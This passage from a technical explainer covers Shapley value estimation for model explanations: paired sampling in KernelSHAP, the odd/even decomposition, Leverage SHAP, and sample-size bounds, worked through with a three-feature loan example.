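where f_j and f_jk are the first and second derivatives at x, and μ and σ are the means and covariances of the background data. For the model x₁ · x₂ at (2, 1), with background rows (0, 0) and (2, 2), this gives (0.5, −0.5). These are the model's exact Shapley values, since the model is itself quadratic. For random forests, which have no useful derivatives, Goldwasser and Hooker shift each numeric feature by one standard deviation and record how the output changes. For conditional values they use a linear approximation and treat the features as normally distributed.

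The ControlSHAP experiments used one simulated and four real datasets. For each dataset and model, 40 predictions were each explained 50 times, with 1,000 coalitions per run. The variance fell by as much as 90% for dozens of features in the best cases, and the rankings of features became noticeably more consistent.

The correction can only remove error that the regression makes on the approximation. With marginal values, the slopes alone contribute nothing, because KernelSHAP already recovers an additive game exactly. Any benefit must come from the curvature, which captures interactions between pairs of features. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that KernelSHAP also recovers pairwise interactions exactly if it evaluates the complement of every coalition. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest combining control variates with complements, but if every v(S) is exact, the regression then makes no error on their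 quadratic approximation, so there is nothing to correct. A gain is still possible when each coalition uses its own small sample of background rows, because the two estimates then share the noise in v(S).

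## Why does sampling coalitions in complementary pairs help?

The complement of a coalition S contains every feature not in S. The Shapley value depends only on how v(S) differs from the value of the complement. The part that the two values share does not affect the Shapley value, but it adds noise to an estimate from a random sample. Evaluating both coalitions cancels this shared part, which includes every pairwise interaction, so paired KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two features. With larger interactions, it is usually still more accurate than unpaired sampling for the same number of evaluations.

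Researchers used pairing for about five years before they could explain it this fully.

### The speed-up and the first proof

Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling for KernelSHAP in 2021. Across four datasets, pairing reduced the number of samples the original KernelSHAP needed by a factor of about nine on average. The reduction was smallest on the cancer data, where the model was a logistic regression instead of a tree ensemble. The paper's pseudocode counts a pair as one sample, although a pair takes two coalition evaluations. If the comparison counted the same way, pairing reduced the number of evaluations by a factor of about 4.5 on average.

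Their proof covers the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which estimates only the vector b. A coalition contributes to feature i's entry in b only if it contains i. Exactly one coalition in a complementary pair contains i, so the other contributes nothing. The two contributions are therefore never positively correlated, so for the same number of evaluations, pairing cannot increase the variance of any entry of b in any game.

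The Shapley estimates combine several entries of b, so their variance also depends on how the errors in different entries are related. Covert and Lee's theorem collects these relations in a matrix:

G = −Cov( z · v(z), (**1** − z) · v(**1** − z) )

Here **1** − z is the complement of the random coalition z. If G is positive semi-definite (aᵀGa ≥ 0 for every vector a), pairing does not increase the variance of any Shapley estimate. The theorem compares n pairs with 2n single draws, so both use the same number of evaluations.

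Some games violate this condition. Suppose v is −1 for each single feature, 1 for each pair of features, and 0 for both the empty coalition and all three features together. Pairing then doubles the variance of all three Shapley estimates. Covert and Lee write that pairing lowers the variance of each estimate in every game, but their proof for all games concerns only the entries of b.

### Exact answers when at most two features interact

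Pairing reduces variance. Mayer and Wüthrich showed in 2025 that it also lets the original KernelSHAP return the exact Shapley values from a small number of pairs if no interaction involves more than two features.

The efficiency constraint fixes the total number of points, so a pair gives the regression two readings of how many points the features in S should have together. One is v(S), what S is worth on its own. The other is v(all features) − v(Sᶜ), what S adds when all the other features are already present, where Sᶜ is the complement. With v(∅) = 0, the regression in effect uses their average:

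[ v(S) + v(all features) − v(Sᶜ) ] / 2

We can measure the contribution of S by adding it to the empty coalition or by removing it from the full one. An interaction between a feature in S and a feature outside S is missing from the first measurement and fully included in the second, so their average credits S with half of the interaction, as the Shapley value does. Both measurements fully include interactions between two features inside S, and neither includes interactions between two features outside S.

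To see this in the loan game, remove its three-way effect of −3, so that v(ABC) is 22 instead of 19. The Shapley values are then (13, 7, 2). Two pairs are enough to find them:

| Pair | Worth of the single feature alone | What it adds to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and BC | 10 | 22 − 6 = 16 | 13 |
| B and AC | 4 | 22 − 12 = 10 | 7 |

C gets the remaining 2 points, and all three values are exact.

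Suppose a program instead uses its four evaluations on A, B, C and AB. Three features form only three complementary pairs, so any four coalitions include at least one pair, here C and AB, but A and B are sampled without their complements. With equal weights, the regression returns (12.4, 6.4, 3.2). The values of 10 for A and 4 for B leave out the half of the A–B interaction that each feature should receive, and the regression only partly corrects for this.

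For d features, d − 1 pairs can be enough, provided they determine every coefficient. With ten features, that means 18 evaluations besides the empty and full coalitions. To determine every coefficient, one coalition from each pair, together with the full coalition, must give d linearly independent rows of ones and zeros. Mayer and Wüthrich state the condition as only d − 1 linearly independent coalitions, which is too weak. With three features, the coalitions AB and C are linearly independent, but they belong to the same pair, so they leave the split between A and B undetermined. With four features, the pairs that start from A, B and AB also fail, because C and D are always either both present or both missing, so the regression cannot divide the credit between them.

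Pairing cannot remove the error caused by the three-way effect. With that effect restored, the same two pairs give (11.5, 5.5, 2), while the true values are (12, 6, 1). The single feature in each pair gets half of the −3, when its correct share is a third. A and B therefore lose 1.5 points each instead of 1, and C loses nothing. Adding the last pair, C and AB, completes the set of coalitions and gives the exact answer.

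### Reversing an order of arrival

The estimator that adds features in random orders can also use pairs. After adding the features in one order, the program adds them again in the reverse order and averages the two results. Statisticians call such opposed samples antithetic. According to the SHAP library's manual, this method is exact when interactions involve at most two features, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved this.

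When features interact only in pairs, a single order and its reverse are enough to give the exact Shapley values. If two features interact, whichever is added second is credited with the whole interaction effect. Reversing the order swaps them, so each gets half on average. In the loan game without the three-way effect, the order A, B, C gives contributions of (10, 10, 2) and the reverse gives (16, 4, 2), which average to (13, 7, 2).

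The method is closely related to paired KernelSHAP. The order A, B, C passes through the coalitions A and AB, and the reverse passes through their complements, BC and C. An order of d features and its reverse therefore evaluate d − 1 complementary pairs. If KernelSHAP receives only those pairs, it returns the same attributions as the average of the two orders. In the original loan game, both methods give (11.5, 7, 0.5).

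The two methods differ when they combine more data. Suppose the features fall into groups that don't interact with each other. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that even one random order of the features gives each group its correct total, because the contributions within a group add up to the group's full worth. If one group has only pairwise interactions, an order and its reverse also give exact Shapley values for each of its features, however complicated the interactions within the other groups are.

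Paired KernelSHAP lacks this property. In a five-feature example, 100 random pairs gave the first feature a Shapley value of −0.859 instead of −0.815, although its only interaction was with one other feature. This example probably overstates the problem. Five features allow only 15 pairs, and 100 draws would usually include all of them, so most of the error probably came from uneven repeat counts. Olsen and Jullum's corrected weights would remove that part of the error.

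Mayer and Wüthrich recommend using the random orders to find groups of interacting features. In their ten-feature example, however, KernelSHAP gave more accuracy per evaluation. One order and its reverse gave less variable estimates than one pair of coalitions, but needed about ten times as many evaluations.

### A second-order fit without the extra coefficients

The exactness result doesn't cover games with larger interactions, and most models produce such games. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that, for every game, KernelSHAP gives the same Shapley value estimates as a regression that also has a coefficient for each pair of features, provided both use the same complementary pairs of coalitions.

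The loan game shows how this can happen. Take the original game and the two pairs A, BC and B, AC. A second-order function can match all four values and the total of 19 exactly, and it can do so in many ways. For any number t, these coefficients work:

| Term | A | B | C | A with B | A with C | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 4 | t | 1 + t | 2 − t | 2 − t |

Each feature's Shapley value under this function is its own coefficient plus half of each interaction it takes part in. A gets 10 + (1 + t)/2 + (2 − t)/2, which is 11.5 for every t. The same calculation gives 5.5 for B and 2 for C. KernelSHAP found these values without any interaction terms, so the second-order function fits the data better but doesn't change the attributions.

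The theorem assumes the full-rank condition, meaning that the sampled coalitions determine every coefficient of the second-order function. The example shows that the two answers can agree even when this condition fails. The second-order function has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients, or 3,160 for a model with 79 features, and fitting them all requires a correspondingly large sample. Paired KernelSHAP gets the same benefit by fitting only 79 coefficients, and Fumagalli, Witter and Musco note that it can run with as few as d + 1 samples.

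In their experiments, paired third-order and fourth-order fits also gave the same estimates. They conjectured that the pattern continues for every odd order, but their proof relied on explicit formulas that did not extend to higher orders.

### The odd part and the even part

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved the conjecture and gave the general reason. Any value function is the sum of two parts:

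odd part: [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ] / 2

even part: [ v(S) + v(Sᶜ) ] / 2

Replacing a coalition with its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. For the loan game without the three-way effect, the parts are:

| Coalition | ∅ | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 22 |
| Odd part | −11 | 2 | −4 | −9 | 9 | 4 | −2 | 11 |
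| Even part | 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |

**The even part has a Shapley value of zero for every feature.** Take a coalition S of size s that contains feature i. In the formula for φ_i, v(S) has the coefficient 1/(d · C(d − 1, s − 1)). The complement has d − s features and leaves out i, so its coefficient is −1/(d · C(d − 1, d − s)). The two binomial coefficients are equal, because choosing which d − s of the other d − 1 features to include is the same as choosing which s − 1 to leave out. The formula therefore becomes

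φ_i = Σ [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ] / ( d · C(d − 1, s − 1) )

where the sum runs over all coalitions that contain i. Anything that S and its complement have in common cancels.

In the table's even part, A contributes −3 when it joins the empty coalition, 3 when it joins B, −3 when it joins C and 3 when it joins BC. Weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these contributions sum to zero. The odd part is much simpler than v. Adding 11 to each of its entries gives 13 for A, 7 for B, 2 for C, 20 for AB, 15 for AC and 9 for BC, which is the additive function with points (13, 7, 2).

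**Pairing fits the two parts separately.** Let p be the regression's error on the odd part of S, and q its error on the even part. The total error is q + p on S and q − p on the complement. Both coalitions have the same weight, so the pair adds an amount proportional to

(q + p)² + (q − p)² = 2p² + 2q²

The products of p and q cancel, so the even part cannot influence the fit of the odd part. The efficiency constraint also fixes the even part of KernelSHAP's additive function at half of v(all features). The coefficients therefore cannot change q, and the regression fits only the odd part.

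Without the complement, the term 2pq remains, and the error on the even part distorts the coefficients. In the table, the even part of A is 8, but any additive function with a total of 22 has an even part of 11, so the value of A on its own is 3 points too low. The value of BC is also 3 points too low, but a low value for BC leaves more points for A, so the two errors cancel when the program evaluates both.

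**Pairwise interactions belong to the even part.** Give each feature the number −1 if it is present and 1 if it is missing. Any game is a weighted sum of products of these numbers, known as its Fourier representation, and a game with interactions up to order k needs products of at most k features. Switching to the complementary coalition reverses every sign, so a product of two features stays the same and a product of three changes sign. Adding second-order terms to a first-order fit therefore changes only the even part, as does adding fourth-order terms to a third-order fit, which is why the paired answers coincide. Third-order terms do affect the odd part, so whether they are worth including is a separate question.

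The decomposition also shows that every sufficient set of pairs gives the same attributions exactly when the odd part of the game is additive. Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using this agreement to test for games with no interactions above order two, but games with higher-order interactions can also pass. One example is a four-feature game that is worth 1 when an odd number of features is present and 0 otherwise. It has interactions of orders three and four, yet every coalition has the same value as its complement, so paired KernelSHAP returns the correct value of zero for every feature, whichever pairs it uses.

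Pairing has a similar effect on other estimators. *Adalina* (2026), which estimates Shapley values and related measures by linear approximation, finds that pairing leaves only the odd part to approximate. For regression, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues use the half-difference directly and keep one row per pair, which halves the least-squares problem without changing the answer.

### When pairing brings little

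A pair requires two evaluations, so pairing helps only if a pair improves the estimate more than two independent draws would. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the large-sample variance of KernelSHAP, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, so the paired method uses twice as many evaluations. Their result therefore does not show which method is better for a fixed number of evaluations.

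The variance formula for KernelSHAP gives a simple answer for large samples. Recall that a coalition's misfit is the difference between its value and the sum of its members' Shapley values. Let O and E be the average squares of the misfit's odd and even parts, weighted as in that formula. With m evaluations, the variance is proportional to (O + E)/m without pairing and 2O/m with it. Pairing therefore reduces the number of evaluations needed by a factor of

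(O + E) / (2O)

It helps when E is larger than O. In the original loan game, O is 0.25 and E is 2.25, so pairing makes each evaluation five times as valuable. The same game gives these total variances for the three estimators:

| Estimator | Independent draws | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 15/m | 3/m |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 639/m | 283/m |
| Random orders of arrival | 24/m | 6/m |

Unbiased KernelSHAP gains less because much of its error comes from sampling the additive part of the game, which pairing does not remove.

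The advantage can be smaller in very small samples. In the loan game, any two distinct pairs give a total squared error of 1.5. The other twelve sets of four coalitions average 2.58 with equal weights, but some have smaller errors than the pairs. The set A, B, C and AB, which had a large error without the three-way effect, now gives (11.8, 5.8, 1.4), with a squared error of 0.24.

In the worst case E is zero, and pairing doubles the number of evaluations needed. Suppose a lender approves an application if it passes at least two of three checks, and v is 1 for any coalition of at least two checks and 0 otherwise. In each pair, one coalition has value 1 and the other has value 0, so evaluating the second adds no information. Pairing also wastes evaluations on an additive model, because KernelSHAP recovers its values exactly from d − 1 suitable coalitions without their complements.

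The same trade-off applies to random orders. The variance of an antithetic estimate is proportional to 1 plus the correlation between the two samples, as *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) explains. Reversing an order therefore helps with a given feature only if its contributions in the two orders are negatively correlated, as *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) notes. In the loan game, the correlation is −0.8 for A and B and −0.5 for C. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023), which divides a regression model's performance among its features, found that reversed orders often made the estimates converge more than twice as fast. The gain was small when the data's covariance matrix was poorly conditioned, as happens when some features are nearly combinations of others.

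Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues likewise warn that pairing is not guaranteed to help, because m evaluations provide only m/2 independent observations of the odd part. In their tests, though, unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset. Those tests used 10,000 coalitions and a regression with higher-order terms, so they do not measure the gain for ordinary KernelSHAP.

The two members of a pair are not independent, so a program calculating standard errors has to treat each pair as one observation and use the averaged reading in place of v(S). Mayer and Wüthrich derive the corresponding formula, which closely matched their simulations.

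## Can accuracy be guaranteed before the model is run?

Accuracy can be guaranteed in advance to some extent. If the model's output has known limits, as a probability does, a formula gives a number of coalitions that is always enough for a chosen accuracy. With 20 features, that number can be about 46,000, or 4% of all coalitions. Sharper guarantees exist for KernelSHAP and for a variant called Leverage SHAP, but they depend on how far the value function is from additive, which nobody knows before evaluating coalitions. The theory has also led to better rules for choosing which coalitions to evaluate.

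### Leverage scores

Suppose someone fits a straight line to ten points, nine at x = 0 and one at x = 1. The slope cannot be determined without the point at x = 1. A program that draws five points at random, allowing repeats, misses that point 59% of the time.

The leverage score of a row in a regression is how much the row's fitted value rises when its observed value rises by 1. The lone point has a score of 1, because the line always passes through it. The other nine score 1/9 each, because the fitted value at x = 0 is their average. The scores add up to 2, the number of coefficients. If the program draws points with probability proportional to their scores, it picks the lone point half the time, so five draws all miss it about 3% of the time.

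For a matrix A, the score of the row a is

ℓ = a (AᵀA)⁺ aᵀ

where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. After drawing the rows, the program divides each row's weight by its probability of being drawn, so that the sampled sums equal the full sums on average. Leverage sampling limits how much any single draw can contribute, so the random errors average out quickly. For a regression with d coefficients, a number of draws proportional to d log d is enough to make the small regression behave like the full one, even if the full one has a billion rows.

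### Every coalition size gets an equal share

Musco and Witter found a formula for the leverage scores of the Shapley regression that avoids going through all 2^d − 2 rows. Leverage scores would normally be useless here because computing them requires that full pass.

They first remove the efficiency constraint. Each feature starts with an equal share of the total, and the regression only has to find how far each feature deviates from that share. The deviations sum to zero. To build this into the matrix, they subtract s/d from every entry in the row of a coalition of size s, so that a present feature has 1 − s/d and a missing one has −s/d. Call the new matrix A. Subtracting the average removes the all-ones part of ZᵀZ, which leaves

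AᵀA = ((d − 1)/d) · (I − J/d)

All d − 1 nonzero singular values of A are therefore equal. A singular value measures how much a change in the coefficients changes the fitted values, so the full regression determines every comparison between features equally well.

The score of a coalition S is now easy to calculate. The squared entries of its row sum to w(s) · s(d − s)/d, and the pseudoinverse multiplies this by d/(d − 1):

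ℓ(S) = w(s) · s(d − s)/(d − 1) = 1/C(d, s)

A coalition of s of the d features separates s(d − s) pairs of features, which exactly offsets the kernel's lower total weight on medium-sized coalitions. The leverage scores of all coalitions of one size therefore add up to 1. To sample by leverage, a program picks a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, and then picks a random coalition of that size.

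With ten features, coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 together receive 22% of the draws, compared with 39% under KernelSHAP's rule. With 100 features, sizes 1 and 99 receive 2% instead of 20%. The regression must still give each coalition the right overall influence, so it weights a drawn coalition of size s, out of d features, in proportion to 1/(s(d − s)). With ten features, a coalition of size 1 counts 2.8 times as much in the fit as one of size 5.

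### The Leverage SHAP algorithm

Leverage SHAP combines this rule with complementary pairs, which remove the error from pairwise interactions, and with sampling that avoids repeats:

1. Set aside two evaluations for the empty and full coalitions.
2. Give every coalition size the same quota. If a size has fewer coalitions than its quota, include all of them and share what is left among the other sizes.
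3. Pick coalitions of each size at random without repeats, always together with their complements.
4. Divide each coalition's kernel weight by its probability of being included, fit the regression, and add the equal share back to each coefficient.

With ten features and a budget of 100 evaluations, Leverage SHAP includes all 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 and about 11 of each other size. The SHAP library also includes those 20. On average, it then uses about 29 of its remaining 80 evaluations on sizes 2 and 8 combined and about 9 on size 5, compared with about 22 and 11 for Leverage SHAP. The methods differ more with 100 features. With the library's default budget of 2,248, the library evaluates all 200 coalitions of sizes 1 and 99, while Leverage SHAP evaluates about 23 of each size.

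### What the theorem guarantees

Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the fitted function is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, if the expected number of coalitions is

m = O( d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) )

The O means "up to a constant factor". The two terms come from two ways in which a sample can mislead the regression:

- The sample may distort the comparisons between features. The first term makes this unlikely to more than double the error.
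- The misfits, which cancel out in the full regression, may not cancel in the sample. What remains has an average of zero and a variance proportional to d/m, which gives the second term.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco state the same guarantee for regressions that include interaction terms, with the number of coefficients in place of d.

A good fit is not the goal in itself, but here it implies accurate attributions. Because all the singular values are equal, the excess error in the fit is a fixed multiple of the squared error in the Shapley values. From this Musco and Witter derive

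‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²

where γ is the ratio introduced earlier to measure how badly the best additive function fits v. In the loan game, the squared misfits sum to 15, and each coalition has a weight of 1/3, so the numerator is 5. The Shapley values (12, 6, 1) differ from the equal share of 6⅓ by 5⅔, −⅓ and −5⅓. The squares of these differences sum to 60.7, and multiplying by (d − 1)/d = 2/3 gives 40.4. Hence γ = 5/40.4, or about 0.12, and an ε of 0.08 would guarantee a relative squared error of at most 0.01.

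Neither part of γ is known in advance, because the numerator depends on the value of every coalition and the denominator depends on the Shapley values. A user therefore can't use the bound to choose a sample size. The ratio γ can also be arbitrarily large. In the example of the patient with a fever and a cough, the two symptoms have equal Shapley values, so the denominator is zero. The bound on the attributions then doesn't apply, though the theorem about the fit still does.

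The bound is also very loose. For the census income data (Adult), which have 12 features, the median γ was 0.40. A relative squared error of 0.01 with 95% probability then requires ε = 0.025, and d/(εδ) is 9,600. The constant in the proof multiplies this by 8 or more. There are only 4,096 coalitions. In Musco and Witter's tests, 120 evaluations gave an average error of 0.004.

The theorem does establish that, for a fixed γ, the required number grows almost in proportion to the number of features rather than doubling with each one. The dependence on γ also appears to be real. When Musco and Witter varied γ in games they constructed with 10 to 16 features, the error of every method they tried rose with γ.

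### Tests on eight datasets

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets from the SHAP library. Four have 4 to 12 features, and the other four, two of them simulated, have many more. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of 100 boosted trees and ran each estimator 100 times, with budgets of 5 to 160 coalitions per feature.

Excluding cases in which both methods could evaluate every coalition, Leverage SHAP had, on average, half the relative squared error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. The error fell by an average of 75% on the three remaining small datasets and 35% on the four larger ones, where sampling matters most. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coalitions evaluated, so a 35% reduction is about what evaluating 1.5 times as many would achieve.

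The tests also included versions without some of the algorithm's components. These are the mean errors with ten coalitions per feature on four of the datasets:

| Method | California | Adult | NHANES | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel sampling, no pairs | 0.0300 | 0.0596 | 0.0542 | 0.1180 |
| Leverage SHAP, no pairs | 0.0124 | 0.0425 | 0.0332 | 0.0672 |
| SHAP library | 0.0030 | 0.0104 | 0.0071 | 0.0231 |
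| Kernel sampling, pairs | 0.0007 | 0.0064 | 0.0077 | 0.0257 |
| Leverage sampling, pairs, repeats allowed | 0.0006 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 | 0.0136 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |

Pairing improves accuracy the most. Removing it from Leverage SHAP multiplies the error by about 5 on Communities and 50 on California, and makes the method much less accurate than ordinary KernelSHAP with pairs. Avoiding repeats helps on small datasets but makes almost no difference on large ones, where repeats are rare.

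Comparing the two paired methods that allow repeats isolates the effect of the leverage scores. Leverage sampling had 38% to 47% less error than kernel sampling on the four larger datasets, and 4% to 26% less on the four small ones.

The large improvement over the SHAP library on small datasets must therefore have other causes. On California, the library's error was more than four times that of simple paired sampling with repeats. California, Diabetes and Adult all have an even number of features, and Olsen and Jullum found that the library doesn't pair coalitions containing exactly half the features. That probably explains much of the gap. For models with few features, fixing the pairing might help the library's users more than switching to leverage scores.

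Musco and Witter also added random noise to every coalition value, as happens when a program estimates each v(S) from a few background rows. With noise of standard deviation up to 0.1, Leverage SHAP had the lowest median error on every dataset where it could not evaluate all coalitions. At 0.5 and above, the noise caused most of the error and the two methods were similarly accurate, with the library slightly better in some cases.

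The version Musco and Witter tested differs from the one in their proof. The proof assumes that the program includes or excludes each pair independently at random, so the number of evaluations is random. The released program instead fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, and therefore samples each size separately, as in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023). Musco and Witter believe that the guarantee still holds but have not proved it.

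They also ran a version that draws the counts at random, after correcting how it drew pairs of coalitions containing exactly half the features. Its mean errors were similar, for example 0.0039 compared with 0.0042 on Adult and 0.0140 compared with 0.0139 on Communities. This version still departs from the proof on NHANES and Communities, where some coalition sizes have more coalitions than the program's integers can represent. For those sizes, it fixes the count and allows repeats.

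### Bounds for KernelSHAP itself

When Musco and Witter first published Leverage SHAP, they knew of no strong guarantee for KernelSHAP with a finite number of samples. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, supplied one that covers KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and the unbiased version. It applies to any rule that draws size s with probability q_s and then picks a random coalition of that size. Let M_s be the average squared misfit among coalitions of size s. For the regression estimators, the distance ‖φ̃ − φ‖ is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

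m = O( V/(δε²) + η · log(d/δ) )

V = Σ M_s · d / ( s(d − s) · q_s )

η = 1 / (the smallest q_s)

ε is a distance in the units of the model's output, not a percentage of the best fit. V/m is the large-sample variance of the estimate, summed over features. With KernelSHAP's own probabilities, it reduces to the variance formula given earlier. The term with η is the number of draws needed to make the regression stable, and it depends on the probability of drawing the least likely size. With 100 features, η is 99 for leverage sampling and 259 for kernel sampling.

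Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also propose a compromise that draws sizes with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)), the geometric mean of the other two rules. The table compares the three rules for ten features. Its last three columns give the factor that multiplies M_s in V, so a lower number means less error from misfits at that size.

| Coalition size | Draws: kernel | Draws: compromise | Draws: leverage | Factor: kernel | Factor: compromise | Factor: leverage |
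|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 39% | 30% | 22% | 5.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 2 or 8 | 22% | 23% | 22% | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 or 7 | 17% | 20% | 22% | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 or 6 | 15% | 18% | 22% | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 7% | 9% | 11% | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Kernel sampling needs fewer draws than leverage sampling if an additive function fits worst for nearly empty or nearly full coalitions, and more if it fits worst for mid-sized ones. With 100 features, leverage sampling needs almost ten times as many draws if all the misfit is at sizes 1 and 99, while kernel sampling needs 2.6 times as many if it is all at size 50. In general, with d features, kernel sampling needs more draws by at most a factor of order log d, and can need fewer by a factor of order d/log d.

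The compromise is the safest of the three for someone who knows nothing about the game. It needs at most about 1.6 times as many draws as leverage sampling, and it can need fewer by a factor of order √d.

These comparisons are not just between upper bounds. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, the ratio of two rules' mean squared errors approaches the ratio of their V's. They also construct a game in which every departure from additivity occurs in nearly empty or nearly full coalitions. Kernel sampling does best in this game and leverage sampling does worst, with the compromise between them. (*Adalina*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, cites this example as one in which the compromise does worse than leverage sampling, which reverses the result.)

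Real models seem to resemble the opposite case, since leverage sampling did better in Musco and Witter's tests. This is probably because the additive function must equal v exactly for the empty and full coalitions, which limits the misfit at nearby sizes. Listing all the smallest and largest coalitions also removes the error from those sizes, so kernel sampling loses its main advantage.

If M_s is the same for every coalition size, kernel and leverage sampling have exactly the same V. Adding a lot of equal noise to every coalition brings a game close to this condition, which fits the near-tie in the noise tests.

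In tests on tree ensembles, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that leverage sampling was slightly more accurate than the compromise and clearly more accurate than kernel sampling. Their evidence is weaker than Musco and Witter's because they explained only one prediction, 100 times over, on each of the smaller datasets. They also applied the methods to images with 3,072 features. The counts of coalitions are then too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so their program simplifies the formulas so that most of these counts cancel out.

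They acknowledge that users cannot calculate the bounds, for the same reason as with γ: V depends on the misfits of all coalitions. After a run, users can instead calculate the standard error described earlier.

### A sample size that can be calculated in advance

A guarantee made before the model is run has to rely on something already known, such as the fact that a predicted probability always lies between 0 and 1. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) gave finite-sample bounds for the estimator that adds features in random orders, for cases where the range or variance of the marginal contributions is known.

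*Adalina* gives a formula for estimators that use each coalition for all features at once. Suppose v(S) always lies between −C and C. The program draws coalitions by the compromise rule and uses the unbiased weighted sum instead of a regression. Then ‖φ̃ − φ‖ is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (4 d N² C² / ε²) · ln(2/δ)

where N is the sum of 1/√(s(d − s)) over all sizes from 1 to d − 1. N² is always below π², or about 9.9, so the number of evaluations is nearly proportional to d.

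For a predicted probability, subtracting 0.5 from every value leaves the Shapley values unchanged and makes C equal to 0.5. With ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Features | Evaluations that guarantee the accuracy | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 46,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 137,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 300,000 | about 10³⁰ |

With fewer than 15 features, evaluating every coalition takes less computation than the guaranteed estimate. With 20 features, 100 background rows and 1,000 model calls a second, the guaranteed estimate takes about 76 minutes, compared with 29 hours for exact values. No attribution will then be off by more than 0.1, and a typical error will be at most about 0.02. Halving ε quadruples the number of evaluations. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only 1.4 times as many evaluations, whereas the same increase makes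 the main term in the bounds for Leverage SHAP and KernelSHAP five times as large.

The improvement comes from treating the error as a single vector. Earlier proofs bounded the error of each feature separately and then added the failure probabilities, which introduced an extra factor of log d. *Adalina* also proves that only the compromise rule minimises this bound. Kernel and leverage sampling both add a factor of order log d, but the difference is small for most uses. By the same formula, kernel sampling needs 4% more evaluations than the compromise with 10 features, 26% more with 100 and 61% more with 1,000.

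The guarantee must hold for the worst bounded game, so it requires far more evaluations than most models need. It also applies to an estimator that is usually less accurate than the regression, and it cannot be used for a model whose output has no known bounds.

### Subtracting what is already known

*Adalina* presents an algorithm of the same name, which subtracts the average of the sampled values from each v(S) in the unbiased sum. Like subtracting v(∅), this lowers the variance. It also keeps the unbiased sum's low memory use, whereas a regression has to store a matrix with d² entries.

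The idea fits into a sequence of increasingly accurate estimators. Each subtracts a better guess from v(S), and only the remainder causes sampling error. These are the total variances in the loan game, where all three sampling rules coincide:

| What the estimator subtracts from v(S) | Total variance |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in Covert and Lee's unbiased version | 639/m |
| The average value, as in Adalina | 153/m |
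| An equal share of the total for each feature present | 76/m |
| The Shapley values of the features present | 15/m |

The equal share is optional in Chen, Seshadri and colleagues' version of the unbiased estimator, and it improved accuracy in their tests. The last row is the original KernelSHAP, whose regression has this effect when there are many samples.

The experiments in *Adalina* agree with this order. They used tree ensembles trained on twelve datasets with 32 to 3,072 features, mostly with 1,000 evaluations per feature, and compared only methods that need little memory. Adalina did consistently well on other attribution measures, but for Shapley values the unbiased estimator that subtracts an equal share could be much better. Pairing already cancels any constant, so it makes Adalina's subtraction redundant.

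### What no estimator can guarantee

An additive game has d − 1 unknowns once the total is fixed, so fewer than d − 1 evaluations besides the empty and full coalitions cannot identify its Shapley values. For regression in general, when observing the outcomes takes most of the effort, Musco and Witter cite results showing that the worst case requires a number of rows proportional to d/ε. Leverage sampling needs d log d + d/ε, which is close to this limit. Other methods reach the limit, but nobody has found an efficient way to run them on a matrix with 2^d rows. The limit applies to regressions with arbitrary outcomes, so it doesn't rule out better estimates for games whose structure a program can exploit.

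A stricter guarantee, that every attribution is within a factor of two of its true value, is infeasible in general. Musco and Witter consider a game worth 0 for every coalition and another worth 0 for every coalition except one. All Shapley values are zero in the first game but not in the second, so the estimator has to tell the two apart. If it can only run the model, it may have to try nearly all 2^d coalitions to find the exception. Access to the model's internal structure doesn't solve the problem in general, because finding the exception is then as hard as circuit satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

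The attributions that such an estimator would miss are tiny. With 30 features, if the exceptional coalition has 15 members and a value of 1, every Shapley value is about ±4 × 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate of zero then has a relative error of 100% but is accurate to nine decimal places. The ratio γ for this game is about 155 million, so the bound on relative error is useless here, while a bound on absolute error such as the one in *Adalina* still holds.

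## Does fitting more than a linear function give better estimates?

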